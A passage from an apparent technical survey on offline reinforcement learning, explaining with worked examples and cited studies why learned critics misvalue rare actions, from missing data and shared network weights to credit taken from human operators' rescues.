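They illustrated this with a small grid, where the behaviour policy walked to the wrong corner and occasionally made a random move. Ordinary updates, which maximise over all actions, spread large errors from the thinly covered part of the grid into the well-covered part. Because random moves leave a few records, the thinly covered part probably contained rare actions as well as unseen ones, and the example doesn't separate their contributions to the errors.

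Their theory does put a price on admitting rare actions. Suppose the target may use only actions whose probability under the behaviour policy is at least some cut-off c. The bound on the final error then contains a coefficient that measures how far such policies can stray from the data, and this coefficient is at most a constant times

1 + γ(1 − c) / ((1 − γ) f)

where f is the smallest share of the data found in any state that those policies can reach. Take a log of 2,000 decisions, with 1,000 at S, 990 after C and 10 at B. A cut-off of 0.05 rules out R, so f is 0.495 and the expression is about 18. A cut-off of 0.005 lets R in, and B with it, so f falls to 0.005 and the expression rises to about 1,800. These are upper limits, so the actual error need not grow a hundredfold. But the guarantee becomes about a hundred times weaker once the policy may take R, even though E remains forbidden.

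### Why a low Bellman error is weak evidence

The 2022 paper by Fujimoto and colleagues, *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, supplies the general rule behind the table. The value error at a pair equals its Bellman error plus γ times the expected value error at the next pair. Applying this repeatedly gives

value error at (s,a) = expected sum of γᵗ × (Bellman error at the pair visited t steps later)

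For R the sum is 0 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. To prove that incomplete data allows wrong solutions, we can split the sum into recorded pairs and missing pairs. Training can bring the recorded part to zero, but the data doesn't constrain the missing part, so it can take any value.

Morimura (2026), in *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation*, applies the same decomposition to state values and concludes that the data must cover the states that the policy visits afterwards. His analysis also requires the behaviour policy to take each action with at least some fixed fraction of the target policy's probability. E fails this condition. His method corrects an existing estimate using a small sample collected by running the target policy, the kind of data that would include E. It reduced the error in every environment he tried, including a simulator of customer relations and three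 simulated control tasks.

Bellman error can mislead even when the data is complete, because errors on the two sides of the equation can cancel. With γ = 0.99, a critic that overestimates the value of every state-action pair by 1 has a Bellman error of only 0.01. If its errors are instead +1 or −1 at random, the value errors are the same size, but the expected absolute Bellman error is 1. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that when the average Bellman error is 1, the average value error can be anywhere between about 0.5 and 100.

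In one experiment, three critics were trained on one complete 1,000-step run of a simulated running robot, so that no relevant transition was missing.

| Training method | Average Bellman error | Average value error |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise the Bellman error directly | 0.41 | 23.39 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.76 | 8.89 |
| Regress on Monte Carlo returns | 2.76 | 2.75 |

Ranking the critics by Bellman error would have put them in exactly the wrong order.

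Bellman error was a less reliable guide to a critic's accuracy when the data had gaps. In the group's tests on logs from noisy versions of an expert, raising the noise from its lowest level to its highest on the running robot cut the direct method's Bellman error from 2.02 to 0.09, but its value error rose from 36% to 50% of the average true value. Among critics trained by this method on data from the expert, lower Bellman error went with lower value error on each of the five robots, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.99. On the log with the least noise, the correlations ranged from −0.46 to −0.83, so critics with lower Bellman error tended to be less accurate.

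These findings concern unseen actions. Every logged action carried noise, so the expert's exact action never appeared in the logs, though at low noise levels many recorded actions were close to it. The paper does not report errors separately for rarely recorded actions. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) treats the weakness of Bellman error as well known. Its loss multiplies the errors by test functions before averaging them, which avoids a separate problem with random transitions, but it still uses only observed transitions.

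Fitted Q-evaluation can overcome some missing data. Fujimoto and colleagues show that a round of it reduces the largest error on recorded pairs whenever γ times the largest expected error at the next step is smaller than the current largest error on those pairs. In the two-action example, the next-step error is 7, so if the estimate for R starts 8 too high, one round reduces its error to 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. The error stays there unless the guess for E improves.

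### Many solutions to one log

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues describe the same difficulty in *Exploiting the Replay Memory Before Exploring the Environment* (2024). An incomplete log is consistent with infinitely many environments, just as the log above fits both one where E yields 5 and one where it yields 12. They prove that ordinary Q-learning on such a log, with a separate value for each state-action pair, need not converge to either the optimal values of the real environment or the best values the log supports. If the maximum in the target covers only recorded actions, the solution is unique. At B, the only recorded action is D, so Q(S,R) returns to 4.5.

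An experiment tested both updates with neural networks in a small grid world where the agent must walk past a cliff to reach a goal. One of the logs contained an optimal action for every state and lacked only some inferior actions. The ordinary update still overestimated the values of most state-action pairs, and its policy chose wrong actions. The restricted update converged to the correct optimum.

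This test is closer to R's situation than the robot experiments are, because the inflated pairs included some that were recorded in the data, with known rewards and next states. Both updates used networks with shared weights, so sharing alone cannot explain the inflation here. However, the test did not compare rare actions with common ones, and a cliff grid is a very small problem.

The Bellman equation can have several solutions even when no data is missing. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) examines this in control problems with continuous states. In one example, the correct solution is (1 + √2) times the squared distance from the origin. Another function, (1 − √2) times the squared distance plus 2√2, also satisfies the equation. It agrees with the correct solution at distance 1 but differs from it by about 2.83 at the origin. Specifying values at the boundary is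 a standard remedy, but it does not rule out the wrong function here, and neither would more logged data.

### Extra-overestimation

So far the guess for E has stayed at 12. In a neural network it can rise, because training R towards 10.8 changes weights that also determine the value of E. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting cycle extrapolation-inflated overestimation, or extra-overestimation. The actor selects an unseen action with an inflated value, which inflates the targets for recorded pairs. Training on those targets then raises the network's guesses for unseen actions.

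The size of the effect depends on how strongly E follows R. Suppose R starts at its correct value of 4.5, E starts at 12, and each rise of 1 in R lifts E by 0.5:

1. The target for R is 10.8, so training raises R by 6.3.
2. The shared weights lift E by 3.15, to 15.15.
3. The next target for R is 0.9 × 15.15 = 13.6, and the cycle repeats with smaller steps.

The values settle at about 17.7 for E and 16.0 for R. If E rises by as much as R, they settle at 75 and 67.5. If E rises by 1.2 for each rise of 1 in R, every round multiplies the increase by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and the values grow without limit. In the two cases that settle, the Bellman error on all recorded transitions is again zero, so a value of 67.5 for R is as consistent with the log as 10.8 or 4.5.

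*Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2021) describes the same loop and proves that gradient descent can diverge in this way. A few records of E would break the loop by pulling E's estimated value back towards 5 in every round. Fakoor and colleagues argue that the effect is much more severe than ordinary overestimation in online learning, where the program would try E and see the result.

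Results on concentrated data fit this explanation. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested algorithms on Atari games with data from a single behaviour policy. The algorithms with the highest scores also had stable value estimates. It attributes the other algorithms' failures to low data diversity and unstable estimates. The link between stable estimates and high scores is a correlation across algorithms that differ in many other ways.

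*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this more directly by changing the next action. It splits the critic's error at a state-action pair into a mismatch in rewards, a mismatch in the value of the next action, and the discounted error at the next pair. It argues that the error grows when the critic's estimate for the actor's next action is uncertain. Its method uses two critics and measures uncertainty as the gap between their estimates. Before computing the target, it shifts the actor's next action slightly in the direction that raises the average estimate minus the uncertainty.

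The paper compares the critics' estimates with actual returns over 1,000 episodes from randomly selected states. On a running robot with data from a half-trained policy, the gap fell from 132.85 for a standard offline method to 17.45. With data drawn equally from an expert and a half-trained policy, it fell from 341.42 to 16.43. In a large maze it fell from 110.89 to 64.32, so more than half of the error remained. Uncertain next actions look like a major source of error in the robot tasks. However, the paper compares each critic with the returns of its own actor, so part of the difference may come from the actors. The averages also mix common, rare and unseen actions.

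### Errors that missing data cannot produce

Missing data explains errors at unseen actions, and those errors affect the estimate for a rare action only through the states that follow it. If R ended the episode with a recorded reward, its target would not depend on any unseen action, so an overestimate of R would have another cause. The same is true if the critic's targets use recorded next actions and the log follows every visit to B to the end of the episode.

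Under this explanation, the inflation should depend on the shortage of data after the action, not on the number of records of the action itself. If R leads back to a state that the common trajectories pass through, that state may have hundreds of records, and the actor's next action will probably be among them. This might happen when a patient misses one standard treatment and returns to it at the next visit. An experimenter could test this prediction by holding the records of R at ten and adding other visits to B in which people tried E.

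The critic can overestimate common actions too, because when actions are continuous, every state has unseen ones, including the state after C. If the critic also overestimated the next step after C by 7, Q(S,C) would be 15.3 against 10.8 for R, and the actor would still correctly choose C. R wrongly appears better only if the critic overestimates the next step after R by more than the next step after C, and by enough to close the gap. Thin coverage at B makes that likely but not certain.

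Several papers extend the argument to rare actions. In a footnote, Gulcehre and colleagues argue that what holds for unseen pairs also holds for rarely observed ones, because networks trained by gradient descent struggle to fit under-represented parts of the data. This conclusion may be right, but it relies on a different mechanism from the one for unseen pairs. Kumar and colleagues' reason for expecting large errors and Su's argument about untrained values both apply to E but not to R. If R's target is accurate and its estimate still stays too high, the error comes from how the network fits R's ten records alongside C's 990.

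## Third explanation: the network gives rare actions the value of common ones

Suppose the target for R is exactly right, at 4.5 on each of its ten records, so that neither luck nor a guess about the next step plays a part. Training can still leave the estimate for R close to 9. The loss weights each action by its frequency, so at S it is

0.99 × (Q(S,C) − 9)² + 0.01 × (Q(S,R) − 4.5)²

A critic with the correct value for each action has a loss of 0. A critic that gives both actions the same value minimizes its loss with their weighted average, 8.955, and that loss is 0.99 × 0.045² + 0.01 × 4.455², or about 0.20. This critic gives R nearly the correct value of C, which raises R's estimated advantage from −4.455 to 0 but adds only about 0.20 to the mean squared error.

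Noise in the returns makes the extra error from borrowing hard to see. If the returns after each action have the standard deviation of 6 assumed earlier, even a perfect critic trained on Monte Carlo returns has a mean squared error of 36. Borrowing raises it to 36.2.

### Why ten records may not correct the value

A loss of 0 is still lower than 0.20, and a flexible enough network would get there if training went on long enough. But other pressures, such as weight decay, compete with the ten records. Weight decay penalises large weights, which tends to favour functions that change little from one action to the next. Let q be the rare action's share of the records and d the gap that the critic learns between C and R. If the overall level is chosen to minimise the loss, the loss is q(1 − q)(4.5 − d)². Suppose a penalty of 0.01 × d² is added for separating the two actions. If each action had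 half the records, the critic would learn a gap of 4.33. With shares of 99% and 1%, it learns a gap of 2.24, which puts R at about 6.7 instead of 4.5. The same penalty applies in both cases, but with a 1% share the rare action contributes too little to the loss to offset it.

The error in R also depends on training time. Suppose an update that raises the estimate for C by 1 also raises the estimate for R by 0.9, and vice versa. Starting from zero, C's 990 records quickly bring C close to 9 and carry R up to about 8.1. R's own records then push it down, but each of those steps also lowers C, and the many updates on C raise both again. The remaining error in R shrinks about 530 times more slowly than the error in C did. If each action had a separate number, R's error would shrink only 99 times more slowly than C's. Gulcehre and colleagues described this difficulty with rare actions.

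### Worse actions gain and better ones lose

Borrowing pulls a rare action's estimated value towards the common action's, whether the rare action is better or worse. If R were worth 12 instead of 4.5, the best single estimate for both actions would be 9.03, and R's estimated advantage would be 0 instead of its true 2.97. The critic would then undervalue an action that was better than standard practice.

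So the sign of the error depends on whose decisions were logged. When competent people depart from their usual choice, it is mostly by mistake, so a critic trained on their decisions will overvalue most of their rare actions. If the usual choice is poor, many rare actions are improvements, and the critic will undervalue those. Sampling noise, by contrast, raises and lowers the estimates for good and bad rare actions alike. If the network is borrowing values from common actions, the estimated advantages should follow the true ones but lie closer to zero.

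### Flat critics on near-expert data

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the network's contribution in a toy task. A car on a line receives a reward of 100 for reaching position 0 and a penalty that grows with the square of its action. Actions range from −1 to 1. The task is small enough to calculate the true Q-values exactly, so the researchers trained a three-layer network directly on them, without bootstrapping or sampling noise. One log contained actions within 0.05 of the best action, and the other contained actions within 0.5 of it.

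The network trained on the wider log reproduced the true values well. The network trained on the narrow log gave almost the same value to every action in a state, including actions far from any in the log. Both networks received perfect labels, so the difference came from the spread of the data. A smooth value function hardly changes near the best action. If the value falls with the square of the distance, an action 0.05 away loses a hundredth of what an action 0.5 away loses, and the narrow log contains almost no information about how steeply the value falls further out.

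The same flatness appeared in critics trained with implicit Q-learning, whose targets use only recorded actions, on near-expert data from a simulated double pendulum and a hopping robot. One actor then learned only to maximise the critic's value, while another, the Decision Transformer, learned to imitate the recorded actions that led to high returns. On the scale used here, an expert scores about 100.

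| Robot | Near-expert log: imitation | Near-expert log: maximising Q | Mostly suboptimal log: imitation | Mostly suboptimal log: maximising Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 91.4 | −4.1 | 36.6 | 52.8 |
| Hopping | 110.1 | 1.8 | 82.7 | 92.1 |
| Walking | 109.2 | −0.2 | 66.6 | 91.2 |

The critic trained on the better log was worse. When a function is flat, its only slope comes from small remaining errors, so an actor that follows the slope can move in any direction. The scores make the critic's error look somewhat larger than it is, because an actor that makes a few bad choices soon reaches states that the log never covered.

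All of this concerns unseen actions. The narrow log had no records outside its band, whereas ten records at S put the value of R at 4.5. The wider log is closer to R's case because it contained poor actions, and the network learned their values. But poor actions were common in that log, not one in a hundred, so neither log shows how well a network fits a few exceptions.

### Random actions that look better than an expert's

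In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Kumar, Zhou and colleagues measured something close to the advantage of actions outside the log. At each recorded state, they drew several actions uniformly at random, took the critic's highest estimate among them, and subtracted its estimate for the recorded action. A positive result means the critic's estimate is higher for at least one of the random actions than for the recorded action.

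They tracked this gap during training on the hopping robot for BEAR, which Kumar, Tucker and colleagues had introduced in 2019 to keep the actor close to the data. With data from a nearly deterministic expert, the gap was positive throughout and kept rising, and the actor's performance eventually declined. With more varied data from a half-trained policy, the gap was still positive but smaller. They also tracked the gap for their own method, which lowers the estimates for actions outside the data relative to those in it, and found that it was generally negative.

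Random actions are almost always worse than an expert's, so a positive gap on the expert data is an error. Missing next steps are a poor explanation for it, because BEAR largely keeps unseen actions out of its targets. The paper attributes the gap to the network's generalisation. It cites earlier experiments by Justin Fu and colleagues, in which narrow data led to wrong values when a network shared weights between state-action pairs, but not when each pair had its own separately stored value.

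Flatness explains only part of this result. A perfectly flat critic would give a gap of zero, and taking the highest of several slightly noisy estimates would make the gap slightly positive, but neither would make it grow throughout training. Like the toy task, the measurement almost entirely concerns unseen actions, because a nearly deterministic expert's data contains very few actions that resemble random ones.

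### When an update moves its own target

The same paper reports errors far too large for borrowing to explain. It compared the value each critic predicted for its actor with the discounted return the actor earned. Two of the methods took the smallest estimate from a group of critics.

| Data for the hopping robot | Smallest of 2 critics | Smallest of 20 critics | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half-trained policy | 26 trillion too high | 885,000 too high | 4 too high |
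| Half-trained and expert policies | 3.7 million too high | 24,000 too high | 66 too high |
| Mixture of many policies | 15 million too high | 2,500 too high | 1,399 too high |

No recorded action was worth close to a trillion, so the network could not have copied that value from a common action. Errors this large require a loop in which raising an estimate also raises its target.

The smallest example has two states and a critic with a single weight w. The critic's value for the first state is w and its value for the second is 2w. The first state always leads to the second, the second ends the episode, and all rewards are zero. Both true values are therefore 0, and w = 0 gives them exactly. With γ = 0.9, the updates work like this:

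- On the first state, the target is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. The estimate is w, so the error is 0.8w, and the update moves w away from zero by 0.8w times the learning rate.
- On the second state, the target is 0 and the estimate is 2w. A change in w moves this estimate twice as fast, so the update moves w towards zero by 2 × 2w = 4w times the learning rate.

If a share p of the updates are on the second state, w grows on average when 0.8(1 − p) > 4p, or p < 1/6. At a learning rate of 0.01, an update on the first state multiplies w by 1.008 and an update on the second multiplies it by 0.96, so five updates on the first state almost exactly cancel one on the second. With 99 updates on the first state for each one on the second, w more than doubles every hundred updates, and after a thousand it is nearly 1,800 times its starting value.

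Unlike most evidence in this field, the example is about rare data. The log contains every transition and reward, and the second state may have thousands of records. The estimates diverge because those records are too small a share of the total.

Computing targets from a lagged copy of the critic does not change the threshold. If training fits w completely before each refresh of the copy, the new weight is 1.8(1 − p)/(1 + 3p) times the old one. This factor exceeds 1 under the same condition, p < 1/6. At p = 0.01, the estimate grows by 73% with each refresh. The copy only slows the growth, because the critic needs many updates between refreshes.

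### Why distant actions can move more than recorded ones

The loop in this example requires an update on one state to move the value of the next state by more than 1/γ times as much. The previous section relied on the same condition when each rise of 1 in R raised the value of the unseen action E by 1.2. In the two-state example, the second value moves twice as far by construction. A trained network has no such rule, so its values may not move this way.

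Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, measured the effect with the neural tangent kernel. For two state-action pairs x and x', the kernel G(x',x) is the dot product of the gradients of their estimated values with respect to the network's weights. An update on x changes the value of x itself in proportion to G(x,x) and the value of x' in proportion to G(x',x). If x* is the next pair, whose value goes into the target for x, the target runs away from the estimate when

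γ G(x*,x) > G(x,x)

They call this self-excitation. For a whole log, let X stand for all the recorded pairs and X* for the next pairs in their targets. The relevant matrix is

A = γ G(X*,X) − G(X,X)

Each small gradient step multiplies the list of Bellman errors by (I + ηA), where η is the learning rate. If A has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, some combination of errors grows at every step. The largest eigenvalue is called the self-excite eigenvalue measure, or SEEM. The analysis covers critics that are linear in their weights, so it applies to the two-state example. There the eigenvalue is 0.8 times the number of first-state records minus 4 times the number of second-state records, which is zero at the same five-to-one ratio as before.

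In tests on standard simulated robot tasks, raising the discount factor raised the eigenvalue, and the runs with a positive eigenvalue were the ones whose estimates eventually passed a million. Within a single run, the estimates stayed stable until the eigenvalue surged. The theory also predicts that, for a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent, the inverse of the error falls in a straight line and reaches zero at a definite step. A line fitted to steps 450 to 500 of one run reached zero at step 605, which is when the network's output broke down. For a three-layer network trained with Adam, the optimiser most practitioners use, the theory predicts that values grow with the cube of training time, and they did.

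The kernel also explains why the actor tends to choose the actions that complete the feedback loop. In a two-layer network without normalisation, raising the value at the point (0.1, 0.2) moved the value at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much. Such a network becomes a linear function far from the origin, and its sensitivity to the weights increases with distance. Updates made elsewhere therefore raise the values of extreme actions the most. In these experiments, the policy's actions shifted to the edge of the permitted range as the values diverged.

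This lets the 990 records of C raise the estimate for R above the estimate for C. Suppose the estimates for C and for E, the unseen action at B, both start at 0, and E's rises by 1.2 whenever C's rises by 1. When C's estimate reaches 9, E's is 10.8, and the target for R is 0.9 × 10.8 = 9.72. R now looks better than C, even though there was no lucky sample and the critic's first estimate for E was too low. The same happens whenever E's estimate rises by more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for each rise of 1 in C's.

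Concentrated data makes this coupling stronger. Kim and colleagues computed the same kernel for their critics. When the data came from an expert, an update at one action moved the values of all other actions by nearly the same amount. When it came from a half-trained policy, the effect shrank with distance from the updated action. A rate near 1 is too low to cause divergence but high enough to cause large errors. In the previous section, such a rate brought E to 75 and R to 67.5.

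Yue and colleagues also kept a random 10%, and then 1%, of the transitions in the logs of three robots. At 1%, values diverged in every offline algorithm they tried, including methods that constrain the actor or deliberately lower doubtful values, and total scores on nine tasks fell to between 50 and 150. A complete trajectory protects against the loop because each next state also receives its own updates, like the second state in the example. Random thinning removes many of these updates.

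The theory leaves out the lagged target network and constraints on the actor. It also assumes that the kernel and the actor's choices stabilize at some point in training, which the paper reports but does not explain. The extreme actions in these experiments do not appear in the data, whereas R does. R's own records limit how far updates elsewhere can move its estimated value, though they do not limit E.

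### Features that grow alike

Shared weights can harm a critic even when its values don't diverge. *DR3* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) examined the critic's features, which are the outputs of its last hidden layer. The critic's value for a state-action pair is a weighted sum of that pair's features, so the values of two pairs tend to move together when the weights change if their features have a large dot product. For the last layer, this dot product is the neural tangent kernel.

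They trained four kinds of critic on 1% of the recorded experience from an agent learning two Atari games:

| Critic | What goes into the target | Feature dot products during training |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Monte Carlo return | Flat and low |
| Offline SARSA | Value of the recorded next action | Flat and low |
| TD-learning | Average value over actions drawn from the behaviour policy | Rising |
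| Q-learning | Highest value among next actions | Rising |

The second and third critics both estimate the value of the behaviour policy, and their targets should agree on average. They differ only in that TD-learning sometimes evaluates an action that the behaviour policy might have taken but that is not in the log. This difference was enough to make the features of consecutive pairs grow steadily more alike, and the TD-learning critic eventually became unstable. Bootstrapping alone was not the cause, since the SARSA critic bootstraps too.

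Their explanation concerns which solution training picks when many settings of the weights fit every target. Random noise in gradient steps makes some of these settings unstable. In a simplified form of the theory, training drifts towards settings that make the following sum small:

Σ [ ‖∇Q(s,a)‖² − γ ∇Q(s,a) · ∇Q(s',a') ]

Here ∇Q is the gradient of a value with respect to the weights. Ordinary regression has only the first term, which favours small gradients. Bootstrapping adds the second, which favours a large dot product between the gradients of a pair and its successor. If every successor is also a recorded pair, its gradient appears in the first term, and the sum cannot fall below (1 − γ) Σ ‖∇Q(s,a)‖². Keeping all gradients small then minimises the sum. If the successor is unseen, the sum does not penalise its gradient, and the dot product can keep growing. The form of the noise is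 an assumption made for convenience.

They also prove that a critic with fixed features will not converge if the dot products between the features of consecutive pairs, summed over the log, are at least 1/γ times the sum of the squared feature lengths. In the two-state example, the features are 1 and 2, so the condition is 1.8(1 − p) ≥ (1 − p) + 4p, which again gives p ≤ 1/6.

In another test, they started training from a critic that already performed well and had low dot products. Further updates on the same log immediately raised the dot products and lowered the score, even for conservative Q-learning, which already corrects for unseen actions. The training loss stayed small throughout. Adding a penalty on the dot products largely prevented the decline. Across 17 Atari games with 5% of the data, the same penalty raised the average score during training from 78 to 106 for conservative Q-learning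 and from 26 to 60 for REM, which combines many critics.

These results show damage to the critic but do not measure inflation. In the two-game experiment, the average value over the log stayed level while the features converged, but that average is a weak check on rare actions, which barely affect it. Similar features make it harder for the critic to give two state-action pairs different values, so borrowing is harder to undo.

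### The same action in the next state

How borrowing works depends on how the network takes in the action. A critic for continuous actions receives the action as an input, so C and R pass through the same weights and nearby actions get similar values. A critic for a short list of actions usually processes only the state and has a separate output for each action. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that values in the second design spread mainly between similar states for the same action, and hardly at all between different actions in one state. The separation is incomplete, because updates on C still change the shared layers that feed the output for R. But the argument suggests that R at S would borrow mostly from R in other states, so an action that is rare at S could look good because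 it works well elsewhere.

They describe a loop that starts when an action earns a reward:

1. An update on (s, a, r, s') with a positive reward raises Q(s,a).
2. The states s and s' look alike to the network, so Q(s',a) rises too.
3. The maximum in the target now tends to select a again at s'.
4. The target becomes r + γ Q(s',a), which raises Q(s,a) further.

If the two values rise together, the loop stops when they reach r/(1 − γ), the value of earning the same reward at every step forever. Suppose R gave an immediate reward of 1 and led to a state with no further reward. Its true value would be 1, but with γ = 0.9 the loop could raise its estimated value to 10, above C's 9. In the original example R gives no immediate reward, so the loop would not start.

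The study counted how often the best-rated next action matched the action just taken while an agent learned the Atari game *Alien*. With 18 actions and 32 transitions per batch, chance alone would give fewer than two matches, and the count stayed well above that. This is weak evidence of error, since repeating a move is often the right choice in such games. A more direct test barred the target from reusing the same action after a reward. This clearly improved the score on *Alien*, but made little difference or was slightly worse on the three other games tested. All of these agents learned online, and the study left actor-critic methods to future work. The mechanism could plausibly occur offline, where few records exist to correct the value of a rare rewarded action, but the study did not test this.

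### Which way the errors point

Borrowing alone never ranks R above C, because a mixture of 9 and 4.5 cannot exceed 9, however little weight the records of R receive. An actor trained against the flat critic has no reason to move from the people's rate of taking R, so it earns 8.955, whereas a better critic would have led it to 9. Borrowing alone can explain this missed improvement, but not an actor that comes to prefer R.

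The result changes when a state has two common actions. Suppose half the other records at S show an action worth 9, half show one worth 6, and R resembles the better one. If the network gives R a value of 9, the average value at S is about 7.5. R still ranks no higher than the action it resembles, but its estimated advantage is about +1.5 when it should be −3.0. An actor that weights recorded actions by the exponential of their advantage, at a temperature of 1, would give each record of R a weight of 4.4 instead of 0.05.

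Borrowing does not by itself make lucky records more likely to decide which action ranks higher either. If it halves the learned gap between C and R, it also halves the part of the gap that came from lucky records, so the order of the two actions stays the same. But errors from other sources, such as the network's random starting weights and its guesses for unseen next actions, do not shrink with the gap and may then be enough to reverse the order.

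Feedback can put R above C, but it can also drive values down. In the two-state example, if w starts at −1 instead of 1, the same updates carry it towards minus infinity. In practice, the actor tilts the loop upwards. As the previous section noted, low guesses do no harm because the actor avoids them, so only a rising estimate for E keeps the loop going. With continuous actions, there are unseen actions in every direction, and the actor needs only one whose estimate is rising. When the critic evaluates a fixed policy, nothing selects for rising estimates, and a downward loop would make the rare action look worse than it is.

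## Fourth explanation: a mistake earns credit for the recovery that followed it

The critic can overestimate R even if R's ten records are typical, the log follows every visit to B to the end, and the network stores a separate value for each action. The people who acted at B may have repaired the damage more skilfully than the actor will, and the bootstrapped update includes their results in R's value.

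Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning produces many records like this. A robot practises a task while an operator watches and takes over when it gets into trouble. Usually the only reward is for success at the end. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) divides a rescued episode into a normal stretch, a poor stretch where the robot goes wrong, and a stretch under human control. Applying the same update to all three carries the final reward back through the poor stretch, as if those actions had helped earn it.

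In the two-action example, suppose an operator took over at B on all ten visits and earned 9 from there, while the actor alone would earn 5. Then

Q(S,R) = 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1

V(S) = 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 8.1 = 8.991

The advantage of R is −0.89 instead of −4.46. This error does not depend on unseen actions, because the log contains R, B and everything the operator did. An actor that imitates recorded actions with exponential weights at a temperature of 1 would weight each record of R by 0.41 instead of 0.012.

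C still ranks first, and R can overtake it only if the critic values the state after R at more than the 10 it assigns to the state after C. This can happen when the operator steps in only after mistakes, because the 990 records of C then reflect how well the robot continues, while the ten records of R reflect how well the operator does. If the operator earned 11 from B, Q(S,R) would be 9.9 and R would have an advantage of +0.89, even though the same operator might have earned far more after C.

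More records do not help, since a thousand rescued visits to B would still give 8.1. Online practice, which would normally correct such an error, does not help either, because the operator takes over at B again and each new record supports the inflated value.

### Whose value the critic learns

The value of 8.1 is correct for the mixture of robot and operator that made the log, and too high only for an actor that must act without the operator. A critic can therefore estimate values accurately for the behavior in its data and still be wrong about the policy in training. This differs from the errors caused by noise, missing data and shared weights.

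In *Reducing Sampling Error in Batch Temporal Difference Learning*, Pavse, Durugkar and colleagues (2020) studied the bootstrapped update for state values, which trains V(s) towards r + γV(s'), with a critic that is linear in its weights. They proved that repeated passes over a fixed batch converge to the exact values of the policy as sampled in the data, meaning one that takes each action as often as it appears in the batch. If a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, but one happens to appear twice as often in the batch, that action gets twice the weight. They call this policy sampling error and distinguish it from transition sampling error, their name for the model bias described in the section on missing data.

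Their correction multiplies each target by the ratio π(a|s)/π_D(a|s) from the first section, with π_D estimated from the batch. Suppose an actor at B can either repair the damage, worth 9, or press on, worth 4. If it repairs 20% of the time, it earns 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 on average.

- If the log shows eight repairs in ten visits, the uncorrected value of B is 8. The correction weights repairs by 0.25 and pressing on by 4, which gives 0.8 × 0.25 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 × 4 = 5.
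- If the log shows ten repairs, the uncorrected value is 9. The only available weight is 0.2, and the corrected value is 1.8, which is much too low.

So the correction works for a rare action at B but fails for an unseen one. Pavse and colleagues proved that the corrected update converges only for data that the policy itself collected. In such data, the mismatch comes from chance and shrinks as the batch grows. If an operator always steps in at B, the mismatch remains however much data is collected.

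Some robot systems deliberately train their critics on a mixture of the robot's actions and a human operator's. *π*0.6* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It trains the value function on all the data collected so far, which can include operator takeovers, and calls it the value function of a "reference" policy. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the same recipe to humanoid robots in shops, and marks every human correction as a good action whatever its estimated advantage. Such a critic estimates an action's advantage as if the same mixture of robot and operator will act afterwards.

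### When the credit is deserved

The actor may learn the repair too. If it repairs with probability q, B is worth 4 + 5q and R is worth 3.6 + 4.5q, so the value of 8.1 for R is too high by 4.5(1 − q). The excess is 3.6 for an actor that repairs one time in five and zero for one that always does. An offline actor that stays close to the recorded actions might well copy the repair if its inputs show what the operator saw.

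How much credit R gets for the operator's success also depends on which next action the target uses. If the target uses the recorded next action, the operator's success raises the target for R directly. The baseline in the study by Liu and colleagues uses the actor's own next action instead. If the actor would press on at B and the critic correctly values that at 4, the target for R is 3.6 and includes no credit for the operator's success. That success then inflates R's value only if shared weights in the network, described in the previous section, raise the estimate for pressing on toward the value of the repair.

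Discounting also lowers the return when the robot takes a detour. At γ = 0.98, the value Liu and colleagues used, a mistake and repair that together add 20 steps reduce the return by a third. A mistake in a rescued episode therefore gets a lower return than the same point in a clean episode, but a higher return than if no one had helped the robot.

Human corrections are also worse than people making this argument tend to assume. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks and judged their actions with a reference critic trained for each task. After a typical corrective action, the robot needed 3.16 times as many steps to reach the goal as after the best action. For demonstrations, the ratio was 1.91. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended further from the goal than it began. Depending on the participant or task, the person's action was better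 than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

People also tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while. At those moments, the robot's action was about as good, relative to the best available, as at other times. So often no single bad action causes a rescue, and a method that removes credit needs a rule for how far back to remove it.

### Taking credit back: the PACT experiments

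Liu and colleagues built a method, PACT, that lowers the critic's targets over the poor stretch. They compared it with HIL-SERL, the system from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), on a real six-jointed arm. The five tasks were pressing down a toaster handle, fitting a block into a shape-sorting board, picking a banana from a plate of other objects, moving an eggplant to a plate, and transferring a part from one peg to another. Each task began with 20 human demonstrations.

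PACT finds the poor stretch with a small network that estimates progress from 0 to 1, using camera images and the arm's position. The network trains on the demonstrations alone, on the assumption that progress rises evenly from start to finish. After a rescued episode:

1. A stretch begins where estimated progress drops by more than 0.045 within four steps.
2. It ends where progress starts rising for three steps in a row, or on the last step before the takeover if no such rise occurs.
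3. At the takeover, the critic rates the robot's proposed action and the human's first action. The penalty D is the amount by which the robot's action scores higher, or zero if it doesn't.
4. Every target in the stretch falls by a share of D.

The corrected target at step t of a stretch that runs from t₁ to t₂ is

y = r + γ Q(s',π(s')) − ω(t) D, where ω(t) = exp(−3 (t₂ − t)/(t₂ − t₁))

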